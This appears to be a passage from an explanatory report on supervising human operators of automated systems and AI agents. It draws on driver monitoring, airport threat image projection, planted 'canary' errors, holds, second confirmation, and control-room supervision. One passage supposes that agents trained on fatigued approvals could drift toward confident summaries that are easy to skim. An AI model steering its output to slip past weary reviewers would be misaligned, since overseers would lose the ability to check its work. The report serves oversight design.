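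That result concerns overload, which is easier to provoke in a laboratory than the gradual loss of attention in someone with nothing to do. Physiological monitoring is most widely used where the condition to detect is simplest. In mining, for example, some haul-truck drivers wear caps or headbands with EEG sensors that monitor for signs of sleep. In cockpits and drone control stations, such monitoring has mostly been limited to simulators and research flights.

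Physiological sensors are hard to use in practice. Their signals vary so much between people that the software usually has to be calibrated to each operator. Jaw and head movements contaminate EEG recordings, and heart rate rises after coffee or an argument as well as during hard work. Operators also have to agree to wear the sensors, which produce data similar to a medical record and raise more serious workplace privacy concerns than a camera does.

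Even a clean EEG signal may show that an operator's brain is busy without showing what it is busy with. A driver absorbed in a game on his phone, for example, is engaged, but not with driving.

### Looking and understanding

Gaze tracking shows where an operator's eyes point, but not whether the operator understood what they saw. People regularly look straight at a hazard without registering it, especially when they are thinking of something else or expect the road to be clear, as operators with good reason to trust the machine tend to.

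A perfect gaze tracker would give the same score to two drivers watching the car ahead, even if one had noticed it drifting to the right and guessed that something was blocking the lane while the other was planning dinner. Only the first would be ready for what came next. In San Antonio, the car in front of the Ford swerved out of the lane moments before the crash. This was the most important warning, but to use it, a driver had to see the swerve and work out why it had happened.

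Gaze data can provide strong evidence that an operator missed a hazard, but only weak evidence that they noticed one. A driver who has not looked at the road for five seconds can't know what has appeared there during that time, but someone can look at a hazard without noticing it. An operator monitoring system can therefore reasonably raise an alarm, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the operator is paying attention.

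### When most alarms are false

An alarm can be wrong too, and how often depends on how rare inattention is. Suppose an operator is inattentive for 2 percent of the minutes in a shift. Suppose also that a detector is right 95 percent of the time in both directions, so it flags 95 percent of inattentive minutes and passes 95 percent of attentive ones. Over 1,000 minutes this gives:

| | Inattentive | Attentive | Total |
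|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| No alarm | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 alarms are true, or 28 percent. The general formula for the share of true alarms is

*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the share of inattentive minutes, *s* the share of those that the detector flags, and *c* the share of attentive minutes that it passes. When *p* is small, the second term in the bottom line dominates. Attentive minutes outnumber inattentive ones by 49 to one, so a small error rate among them swamps the real cases.

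A supervisor watching 16 operators, which was Uber's ratio at Tempe, would get about 520 alarms in an eight-hour shift, more than one a minute. About 375 of them would be false. The supervisor could not check each one properly, and would probably start to dismiss alarms on sight and develop an approval habit much like the operator's.

If the alarms go to the operator, false ones are annoying. A driver who hears 49 false chimes and 19 justified ones in 1,000 minutes learns that the chime usually means nothing and looks for a way to silence it. If the alarm triggers the brakes directly, a false one can endanger the cars behind.

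Improving the detector helps only if it becomes very good at recognising attentive minutes. With everything else the same, it would have to classify 99.8 percent of them correctly for nine in ten alarms to be true. A simpler remedy is to sound the alarm only after the detector flags two minutes in a row. If its errors were independent and the inattention lasted, 88 percent of alarms would then be true, but it would miss about one case in ten instead of one in twenty. But errors tend to repeat. Sunglasses that confuse the camera in one minute will confuse it in the next. The extra minute is also too long to wait in a car.

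The detector looks much more useful for comparing operators over a whole shift than for judging single alarms. If it monitors someone who is inattentive 34 percent of the time, which is how much the Tempe operator looked down, 91 percent of its alarms are true. That person also sets off about 21 alarms an hour, against four for the ordinary operator. A supervisor who ignored single alarms and called whoever had five times the usual number would seldom be wrong. This requires a running count for each operator and an established normal rate for the route.

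### Inferring failure from distance

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has suggested measuring whether operators intervene before the machine's mistake becomes dangerous, instead of monitoring their eyes or brains. By this measure, an operator who has done nothing when the car comes closer to an obstacle than a safe distance has failed, whatever the cabin camera recorded.

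A simple version of the safe distance is

*d* = *vt* + (*v*² − *u*²) / 2*a*,

where *v* is the car's speed, *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead, *t* the time the driver needs to respond and *a* the rate of braking. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes bite, and the second is the extra distance needed to stop behind a vehicle that brakes equally hard.

In the San Antonio crash, *v* was 33.4 metres per second and *u* was zero. With a response time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, *d* is about 163 metres. The Ford reached that distance 4.9 seconds before impact. At that moment, Ford's monitor classified the driver as attentive, but he was looking at the touchscreen.

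Unlike gaze tracking, the method catches a driver who stares at the road without taking it in. It also needs no camera in the cabin and no theory of what attention looks like. Breaches of the safe distance are much more common than crashes, so a company testing cars can count the breaches each operator allowed and find out, before anyone gets hurt, who is slow to intervene.

A minimum safe distance works badly as a live alarm. A breach occurs at the last moment when an ordinary response would still be enough, so a warning issued then leaves the operator no spare time. The designer can add a margin, but a larger margin brings back false alarms. The car also has to detect the obstacle to measure the distance to it. In San Antonio the Ford's automatic braking never registered a hazard ahead, so a distance alarm fed by the same sensors would not have sounded. Unless the car has a second, independent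 set of sensors, this way of measuring the operator's attention fails when the car's own detection fails.

The distance measure works only when the machine makes mistakes, so it misses an operator who sleeps while the software drives perfectly. Gaze tracking would flag that operator on the first night, but it would also raise many false alarms. The two are better used together, with gaze as an early but unreliable sign and distance as a late but fairly reliable one.

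### Who sets the threshold

The choice between missed drivers and needless chimes is partly a matter of law. Since July 7, 2026, every new car and van sold in the European Union must have a distraction warning, as the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced. The technical requirements, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), are looser than Euro NCAP's:

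| | Ford BlueCruise (2022) | EU law | Euro NCAP, for top ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long look away | 5 seconds | 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h, 6 seconds from 20 km/h | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks | Not counted | No requirement | 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Resets the clock | 0.2-second look at the road | Maker decides, but not a flicker under 0.05 seconds | 2-second look at the road |
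| Phone at top of wheel | Not detected | No requirement | Must detect |

The EU rule mainly covers glances more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level. It excludes the windscreen and a margin around it, so the Philadelphia driver's phone would not have triggered a warning. Makers must keep false alarms to a minimum. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it must come back on at the next start. Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning* describes how one maker does this, and states that by default the camera's images never leave the car. A maker may also have the warning switch off automatically during partial automation, provided the automation has a suitable monitor of its own. In 2026 a UN working group on vehicle rules received a proposal for an international regulation based on the EU's (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026).

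The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to develop one and then require it. NHTSA has done research, some of which it presented in November 2025, but has not proposed a rule. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, called the need urgent in March 2026 and asked again.

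NHTSA can still act on particular cars by treating weak driver monitoring as a safety defect. In December 2023 it pressed Tesla to recall nearly all the cars the company had sold in the United States because their monitoring was too lax (AP, 2023). The recall updated the software to add more alerts and limit where the driver-assistance system would work. NHTSA has since questioned Tesla about a function that it feared would encourage drowsy drivers to turn on Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable partial automation.

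Tesla's record since the recall shows how easily software can raise or lower the threshold. Tesla stopped requiring hands on the wheel in the United States in 2024, when it switched to monitoring drivers by cabin camera. A 2025 update made the camera less sensitive to brief glances away, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*, and a Tesla vice president called the change "much needed". In December 2025 an owner wrote that he had looked at his phone without getting a warning and asked whether he could text while the car drove. Texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states, but Elon Musk replied that the owner could, "depending on context of surrounding traffic", according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive*.

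A June 2026 update improved tracking of the driver's gaze and the handling of glasses, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026). It did not necessarily make the rule for warning the driver stricter. Informal tests described in Tesletter's *Issue 412* found that warnings came quickly in the fastest driving mode, while the standard mode allowed phone use for long periods. Adjusting the rule to the risk is sensible in principle, but the monitor is meant to prevent long spells on a phone at ordinary speeds.

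What counts as an attentive Tesla driver depends on the country. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, citing the trade site Electrek, reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved a stricter version of Tesla's driver monitoring, which gives earlier warnings and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, and that ten other countries have recognised the approval.

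Drivers still report falling asleep. In October 2026 a 22-year-old drove a Tesla through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. He reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that nobody has confirmed the system was active.

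Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety figures supporting exemptions from vehicle rules, reports that a monitoring warning came in the seven seconds before only 2.5 percent of 513 million automated lane changes in North America. Tesla says this demonstrates "high driver attentiveness". But the number of warnings depends on the rule that triggers them, and a laxer rule would make the same drivers look more attentive. The driver in San Antonio would also count as attentive by this standard, since his last warning came eight seconds before he hit the Honda.

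## Can an operator's decisions be checked as they are made?

An operator can watch the screen and still approve a harmful action by an AI agent, and a gaze camera would not detect the mistake. But operators who approve, reject or override a machine's proposals leave a record of each proposal, their response and how long they took. The record rarely includes the right answer, because the operator would not be needed if someone already knew which proposals were wrong.

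A supervisor can search the record for patterns associated with careless review, or give the operator proposals whose right answers are already known.

### Patterns in the record

Review time is the easiest pattern to measure. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when reviews get shorter while the share of approvals stays constant, or when complicated proposals take no longer than simple ones. But reviews can also get shorter because the operator knows the work better, or because the agent's requests may have become easier. A long review is weak evidence of careful checking, because a clock that starts when the request appears also counts time the operator spends on other things.

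Comparing the time spent reviewing simple and complicated proposals is the better test, because practice should shorten both reviews but complicated proposals should still take longer. Suppose an operator used to take 5 seconds over a request to read a file and 40 seconds over a request to change a customer database. If those times drop to 3 and 25 seconds, the operator has probably got better at the job, but if they drop to 3 and 4, the operator has probably stopped reading. Software can also query an approval on the spot if it came too quickly for the operator to have read the proposal, such as two seconds for a 500-word plan.

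Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether an operator asks for more information as the stakes rise, because a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. They have not tested this. Requests also depend on the design of the screen. If developers put the relevant file next to the approve button, operators will stop asking for it. A lack of requests is therefore most informative when the screen has not changed and the operator used to ask.

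### When overrides become rare

A falling override rate is harder to read, because it depends on both the machine and the operator. Let *q* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong proposals that the operator overrides, and *f* the share of sound ones that the operator overrides by mistake. Then

override rate = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

Suppose the rate falls from 10.8 percent to 5.5 percent over a few months. Either the machine has improved or the operator has grown complacent:

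| | Before | Better machine | Complacent operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals (*q*) | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Wrong ones caught (*h*) | 90% | 90% | 37% |
| Sound ones overridden (*f*) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Override rate | 10.8% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Errors in 200 approved proposals | 2 | 1 | 13 |

The last row shows one way to tell them apart. A second person re-examines a random sample of what the operator approved and counts the errors. With 200 approvals, the difference between 1 error and 13 is easy to see. But the reviewer must be able to recognise the errors, and by then most of the actions will already have happened.

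Two easier comparisons use records the supervisor already has. If several operators work with the same machine and it has improved, all their override rates should fall together. A machine doesn't normally improve over a shift and get worse overnight, so an override rate that falls during each shift and recovers the next day points to fatigue, unless the afternoon's work is easier.

Fatigue can raise the override rate as well as lower it. In a 2017 study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer computerised reminders and warnings the more they received. Dismissing a warning takes one click, just as approving an agent's request does. Tired operators probably drift toward whichever answer is easiest, so a supervisor has to know which answer that is to interpret a change in the override rate.

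### False weapons in real bags

Planted test items avoid much of this guesswork, because whoever plants an error knows it is there. Airports have used them for more than twenty years. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the basic principle to discussions of radar monitoring in the 1960s.

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real bags. For cabin baggage it works as follows:

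1. The software picks a threat image at random and merges it into a passenger's bag at a random position. Airports do this with 1 to 4 percent of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted.
3. If it was, the software removes it and the screener inspects the bag again, since it could still hold a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.
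4. If the screener doesn't respond within a set time, a message reports the miss.

Threat image projection (TIP) gives airport security screeners their results within seconds, but supervisors usually review them much later. The system stores each response under the screener's login, and airports and authorities often add up the scores over half a year. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and many airports then make them pass a test before they can screen bags again. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

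Planting threats to test screeners also changes their task. Real weapons are extremely rare, and people miss rare things more often. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images resembling packed luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, attribute the effect to a shift in response tendency, in which people who rarely find a target become more likely to answer that there is none. Planted threats make targets more common, which should keep screeners more willing to raise an alarm.

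### What the airports learned

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest test of whether TIP scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. It covers four years of records from a European airport, with 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted threats. It compares the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

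Screeners caught 79 percent of these items. A TIP score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of catching an item by nearly half, which would take an average screener from 79 percent to about 85 percent. An earlier study had found a modest link in one data set and none in another, so this result is useful confirmation. Screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real items, so the scores can rank screeners or show a trend, but they overstate how many real weapons get caught.

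Scores can also fail to distinguish one screener from another. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared each screener's results on odd and even days. The correlation was 0.33 for 333 cabin-baggage screeners after seven months, and 0.70 for 74 checked-baggage screeners after one month. The checked-baggage system used more difficult images and showed complete bags prepared in advance. Most cabin screeners caught nearly all the planted items, so their scores differed mainly by chance.

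Hofer and Schwaninger also found that screeners differed greatly in how readily they raised alarms. In the cabin study, individual screeners raised alarms on anywhere from zero to 19 percent of the bags without a planted threat. The supervisor has to count false alarms too, because a screener who stopped every bag would catch every planted weapon, just as an operator who rejected every proposal would catch every planted error. The checked-baggage system measured false alarms by planting harmless bags among the dangerous ones.

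### Approval fatigue

Approving an AI agent's actions is similar to screening baggage, since requests keep coming and nearly all of them are harmless. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and it cited approval fatigue as a reason to let software make some of the decisions.

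Perfectly careful users would also approve 93 percent of requests if the other 7 percent were unreasonable, so the approval rate doesn't show that users were careless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study from 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run with automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the run. A supervisor who counted only approvals would miss the extra interruptions and think they were getting more careless. Anthropic sells the agent it studied, and neither the approval rates nor the interruption rates show how many harmful actions got through.

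Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of how developers oversee coding agents. Experienced developers assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work. They fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover a mistake, which are the cases that most need a human reviewer.

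Operator fatigue may also make the agent worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals, so if tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's style shifts toward such summaries as its operators show signs of tiring. The worry is plausible, but they infer it from related findings and don't demonstrate it.

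### Planting errors in an agent's work

They propose measuring judgement directly by planting known errors in the agent's output and seeing whether the operator catches them. They call these errors canaries, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The two studies they cite for planted errors, by Hofer and Schwaninger and by Buser and colleagues, are airport studies of people looking for weapons in X-ray images.

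Some of the airport design carries over easily. When an operator catches a planted error, the software can withdraw it and show the agent's real proposal, much as a screener inspects the bag again. When an operator misses one, the software must intercept the approval because, unlike a planted image of a bomb, a planted command to delete a folder can do harm if the computer runs it.

Choosing which errors to plant is harder, because an agent's mistakes can have little in common, whereas weapons come in a limited number of shapes. An operator who catches the agent deleting the wrong folder might still approve an email that sends one client's records to another. So the planted errors need to resemble the agent's recent real mistakes, which someone has to keep collecting.

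Someone must also plant the errors. At an airport, the organisation that the screener works for runs the test. Many people who use AI agents have no supervisor, and they approve the steps of a task that they set and want finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever reviews an agent's output should not benefit from its approval. An employer could arrange for such a reviewer, but someone working alone would have to rely on the agent's maker to plant the errors.

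### How much ten planted items can show

Suppose a supervisor plants ten errors and flags any operator who catches seven or fewer. If the operator's true rate of catching errors is *p*, and the errors are equally difficult and independent, the chance of a flag is

1 − [45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰].

The terms in the square brackets are the chances of catching exactly eight, nine and ten errors. For an operator who catches 60 percent of errors, they are 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006, so the chance of a flag is 83 percent. The table also gives the figures for 20 items with a cut-off of 15 or fewer.

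| Operator's true rate | Flagged after 10 items | Flagged after 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 4% |
| 80% | 32% | 37% |
| 70% | 62% | 76% |
| 60% | 83% | 95% |

Ten items distinguish fairly well between an operator who catches 60 percent of errors and one who catches 90 percent. For operators between those rates, the result depends heavily on luck. An operator who catches 80 percent has about a one in three chance of being flagged.

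As with gaze alarms, a flag is weaker evidence than the 83 percent suggests. If ten operators in a hundred have slipped to 60 percent and the other 90 are still at 90 percent, the test will flag about eight of the ten and about six of the 90, so almost half the flagged operators will not have slipped. A sensible supervisor would give a flagged operator a break and ten more items before considering anything harsher.

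Measuring airport screeners' skill took many more test items. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. Scores that decide whether someone needs retraining should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 planted threats per screener. From the same data, ten threats would give a reliability of about 0.16. This is compatible with the table, because the screeners mostly had high hit rates and differed little. Ten items are enough to identify an operator who has got much worse, but not to rank competent ones.

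Even airport screeners can see too few threats to be scored reliably. In the last half-year of the study, most screeners scored close to the maximum, so it took 324 threats to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82 percent of screeners had seen fewer. A supervisor who ordered retraining based on those scores would have been acting partly on chance.

Planting ten test items at one an hour takes ten hours, which is longer than most shifts. An operator whose detection rate has fallen to 60 percent approves four in ten harmful proposals during that time. If the only real harmful proposal arrives in the second hour, the supervisor may not learn of the decline until the next day. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study of threat image projection (TIP) data in which screeners' performance dropped after ten minutes when workload was high. Hourly items would usually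 not reveal such a drop in any one operator.

Planting fake requests more often shortens the wait for results. If an operator reviews 100 requests an hour and 2.9 percent are planted, the rate at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, ten planted requests take about three and a half hours to appear. With more planting, the operator spends more time on fake requests and may come to treat every suspicious request as a test. The results are more useful for setting rules than for checking one operator during a shift, since a manager can pool them across many operators and set shift lengths by how long people stay reliable.

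### Gaming the measures

Any of these measures can lose its value once operators know about it and benefit from a good score. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it applies to their proposals. Without reading anything, an operator can lengthen the recorded review time by leaving a request open before approving it, raise the override rate by rejecting a few harmless proposals each day, and open the evidence with a single click.

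Checks with planted items are harder to fake, because the operator has to find the error. But an operator can learn to recognise the plants. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 cabin-baggage screeners to rate a sample of threat image projection (TIP) images from their airport. The screeners judged that 34 percent contained visible artefacts or an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon too large for the place where it appeared. A screener who looks for poorly merged images instead of weapons can score well and still miss a real gun. The researchers think TIP still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

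Screeners can also score well by remembering the test images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, TIP scores rose over the four years, while the airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 percent. They also recommend keeping the covert tests, partly because screeners who meet only planted threats may relax once the system shows that a bag contains no planted threat.

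Operators have more reason to game a measure when more depends on it, so they have a strong reason to cheat if missed items affect their pay and little reason if a supervisor responds by offering a break. The risk of gaming is therefore a better argument against using the scores to set pay than against collecting them, though collecting them raises separate objections about surveillance. Using several measures together also helps, because an operator who leaves requests open to fake a long review will still miss planted errors.

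### Stopping a single decision

Planted items and patterns in the record can show that an operator's performance is declining, but a supervisor can withdraw an approval the operator has just given only if the system delays the action. A hold delays an approved action for a set time so that a supervisor can cancel it. With second confirmation, the action waits until another person also approves it. Some laws already require this for particular decisions.

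A hold and a second confirmation differ most when the supervisor does nothing. A held action goes ahead when the hold expires, but an action that needs a second confirmation never goes ahead without one. A hold therefore suits actions that someone can undo with moderate effort, such as publishing a draft on an internal site. Deleting the only copy of a database calls for second confirmation, because a hold could expire while the supervisor was away.

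A hold also sets how long the supervisor has to check a decision. In the earlier drone example, the supervisor had 120 seconds because the drone needed that long to reach the crowd. If the software had held the new route for two minutes while the drone hovered, the supervisor would have had those two minutes wherever the crowd was. This works only for machines that can safely wait, such as an AI agent, and not for a car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour or an interceptor that has to meet an incoming missile.

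Holding every request for review would take too much time. If an operator handles 400 requests a day and a supervisor spends five minutes on each, the supervisor needs 33 hours. Faster reviews can be ineffective. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Holding only 2 percent of the requests, at five minutes each, would take the supervisor 40 minutes a day.

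The organisation can decide in advance which actions are always held, such as payments above a limit or anything irreversible. The signals described earlier might also trigger a hold, for example when an operator approves a request faster than anyone could read it, or approves anything consequential just after missing a planted error. These signals are too unreliable to justify disciplining anyone, but a false alarm here only delays an action by a few minutes.

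A second approver can also slip into routine approval, especially after seeing that a colleague has already agreed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having operators record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The second approver could do the same, with the first operator's decision hidden until both have answered. This takes longer because the second approver has to work through the request from the beginning, so it makes sense only for the few decisions that can do serious harm. The supervisor can also plant errors among those requests to check whether the second approver is still reading them.

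## Which supervisors have been placed above operators in civilian work?

A second approver is only one kind of supervisor that employers and regulators have placed over operators. Airport towers, nuclear control rooms and ships have older ones, some with decades of accidents to learn from. Four designs recur, and they differ mostly in what happens when the supervisor disagrees or does nothing:

- A superior can overrule the operator, but the operator's decision stands if the superior stays silent.
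- An independent adviser can warn the operator but cannot overrule.
- A peer has to agree before anything happens, so silence stops the action.
- An automatic alert detects a sign of trouble and calls someone, who still has to be able to act.

| Arrangement | Who or what is watched | Information | Power | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch supervisor, US air traffic control | Controllers | Traffic displays, what controllers say | Moves staff, splits or merges positions | Timely help for controllers, efficient staffing |
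| Shift supervisor, US nuclear plant | Licensed operators | Plant instruments, crew reports | Can order any action | A senior licence holder must be in charge |
| Shift technical advisor, US nuclear plant | The plant, and the crew's reading of it | Same instruments, often a separate safety chart | Advice only | The Three Mile Island accident |
| Two-person check, EU AI Act | A biometric match | The match and the images behind it | Either person can block action | Serious consequences of a wrong match |
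| Watch alarm on a ship's bridge | The officer on watch | Whether the officer presses a button | Calls the captain | Officers asleep on watch |
| Operations supervisor, proposed US drone rule | All drone flights and staff | Left to the company | Final authority | Highly automated flights without a traditional pilot |

### A superior who can overrule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs most of the country's air traffic control. Controllers direct pilots rather than autonomous machines, but their job resembles an operator's because they watch displays on which little goes wrong and must act quickly when something does. A watch supervisor oversees them. Under the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), the watch supervisor keeps track of traffic and conditions, gives controllers timely help and makes efficient use of the staff. A manager, a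 supervisor or a controller-in-charge (a controller running the shift) can do the job.

The arrangement failed at Washington National Airport on January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from the airport at about 8:48 p.m., killing 67 people, according to NTSB testimony (2026). One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airport's other traffic. The tower had combined the two positions during a busy period, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

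About ten minutes before the collision, the controller told the supervisor that he felt "a little overwhelmed", The Washington Times (2026) reports. The supervisor did nothing to reduce the controller's workload. In a later interview, the supervisor remembered only one of the five helicopters that had been in the area. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, asked how that was not complacency. Memory after a disaster is unreliable, so the interview is weaker evidence than the supervisor's failure to act on the warning. Still, the supervisor seems to have been less aware of the overall situation than the controller was, even though following it was the supervisor's job.

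The supervisor had ten minutes, which is a long time in live supervision, and didn't have to detect anything because the controller had reported his own overload. That would probably have been enough time to hand the helicopters to another controller if one was free.

The NTSB counted among the causes the workload of the combined positions, the tower team's loss of situation awareness, and the absence of any process for assessing risks as they arose. In the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), investigators said that the tower's procedures gave supervisors no guidance or tool for spotting and ranking risks, and that one would have helped. This is plausible but untested. With a checklist, the remark "a little overwhelmed" might have led to splitting the positions without the supervisor having to judge how serious it was. The board also found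 that the FAA had placed the helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, which a checklist would not have changed.

The FAA has since rewritten the supervisor's duty. Its *Facility Operation and Administration* (2025), dated three weeks after the collision and probably drafted before it, introduced the concept of "operational oversight". The FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* defines this as leading the operation through "intentional engagement, situational awareness, and accountability". The new wording makes clear that the supervisor must pay attention but, like Uber's rule against phones, it gives the organisation no way to notice when the required behavior is missing.

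When a supervisor also works as a controller, nobody supervises them. In March 2011, a supervisor working alone overnight as the controller in the Washington National tower fell asleep, and two airliners landed without the tower's help. The FAA (2013) later ordered back-up procedures to reduce the vulnerability it considered "inherent" in midnight shifts with a single controller.

Whenever a reactor at a US nuclear plant is running, federal rules require a licensed operator at the controls and a second person, with a senior operator's licence, in the control room. The shift supervisor holds a senior licence, commands the crew and can order any action, including a shutdown.

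But a superior who shares a room with the operators for months can pick up their habits. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The order described months of sleeping and inattention, mostly at night, by staff that included shift supervisors. The plant had the required number of people with the required authority, but no one on the night shift had a reason to report the others.

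A superior's main advantage is speed, because they can act without persuading anyone. This power is of little use if the superior misses the problem, and an observer can't tell from a superior's inaction whether they checked the operator's work or ignored it.

### An adviser with no authority over the controls

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed that a supervisor can also be alert and still be wrong. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A panel light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested that the reactor system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling in the first five minutes. The shift supervisor came into the control room and accepted the same explanation.

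The leak continued for about two hours and twenty minutes, until someone closed a back-up valve. Accounts usually credit the suggestion to a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift. His instruments were no better than the crew's, but unlike them he had not spent two hours believing that the leaking valve was shut.

The NRC responded by requiring a shift technical advisor at every plant from 1980. The advisor needed a degree in science or engineering, or equivalent knowledge, and training in how the plant behaves in accidents. Advisors counsel the shift supervisor and don't touch the controls. At many plants, while the operators follow their procedures in an emergency, the advisor uses a separate chart to check whether the core is being cooled and whether heat is leaving the system. The advisor can therefore notice that the reactor is overheating without knowing which valve has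 failed.

The NRC also told companies that the shift supervisor should not become absorbed in any single task during an emergency. A supervisor who steps in to help with one task can lose track of the overall situation.

Advisors did not have to stay in the control room, as long as they could get there within ten minutes. At Three Mile Island, an advisor who took ten minutes to arrive would have been too late to stop the operators from cutting back the cooling water. But the worst damage began only after the operators turned off the last of the main coolant pumps, about 100 minutes into the accident, so the advisor would have had an hour and a half to question the crew's explanation.

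Ten minutes is too long to wait for the advisor in a faster accident. When the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all the water feeding its steam generators in June 1985, the advisor was on a 24-hour shift and not in the control room. By the time he arrived, the operators had largely brought the plant back under control.

A crew can also ignore its adviser. The engineers often had less experience of running the plant than the people they advised, and they had little to contribute on a normal shift, so it was hard for them to earn the crew's respect. In 1985 the NRC let plants give the adviser's job to one of the crew's senior operators, including the shift supervisor. This meant that someone the crew would obey had the engineering knowledge. But when the shift supervisor is also the adviser, there is no independent person to say that the crew's explanation is wrong, and the post was created to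 provide one.

Some newer reactor designs drop the technical advisor. In 2021 the NRC accepted a staffing plan from NuScale, a designer of small reactors, with three licensed operators for up to 12 reactors and no technical advisor. NuScale argues that its reactors can cool themselves for a long time without anyone's help. Having more time to respond is a reasonable argument for fewer supervisors, but it depends on the design working as calculated.

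Nobody knows how many accidents the advisors have prevented, because the NRC introduced them along with better training, new emergency procedures and changes to control rooms, and their effect can't be separated out in the industry's later record. The best argument for them is still Three Mile Island, where a man who arrived at six in the morning suspected the valve.

### A peer who must agree

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a peer's agreement before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, in which software compares people's faces or other physical traits with a database, usually without their taking part. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates. Member states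 can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which include many of the most likely users, where the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

The rule does not apply yet, so there is no record of how well the check works. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the Act's obligations for this group of high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the later date applies to biometrics. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their makers change the design significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

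Like any second confirmation, this one fails safely, because nobody makes an arrest based on the match if the second person is asleep, busy or unsure. By contrast, a tower supervisor who fails to respond leaves the controller with too much work.

But the check can catch only false matches. The two people never see anyone the software failed to match, so they can't correct that error. Like a hold, the check also suits only work that can safely wait.

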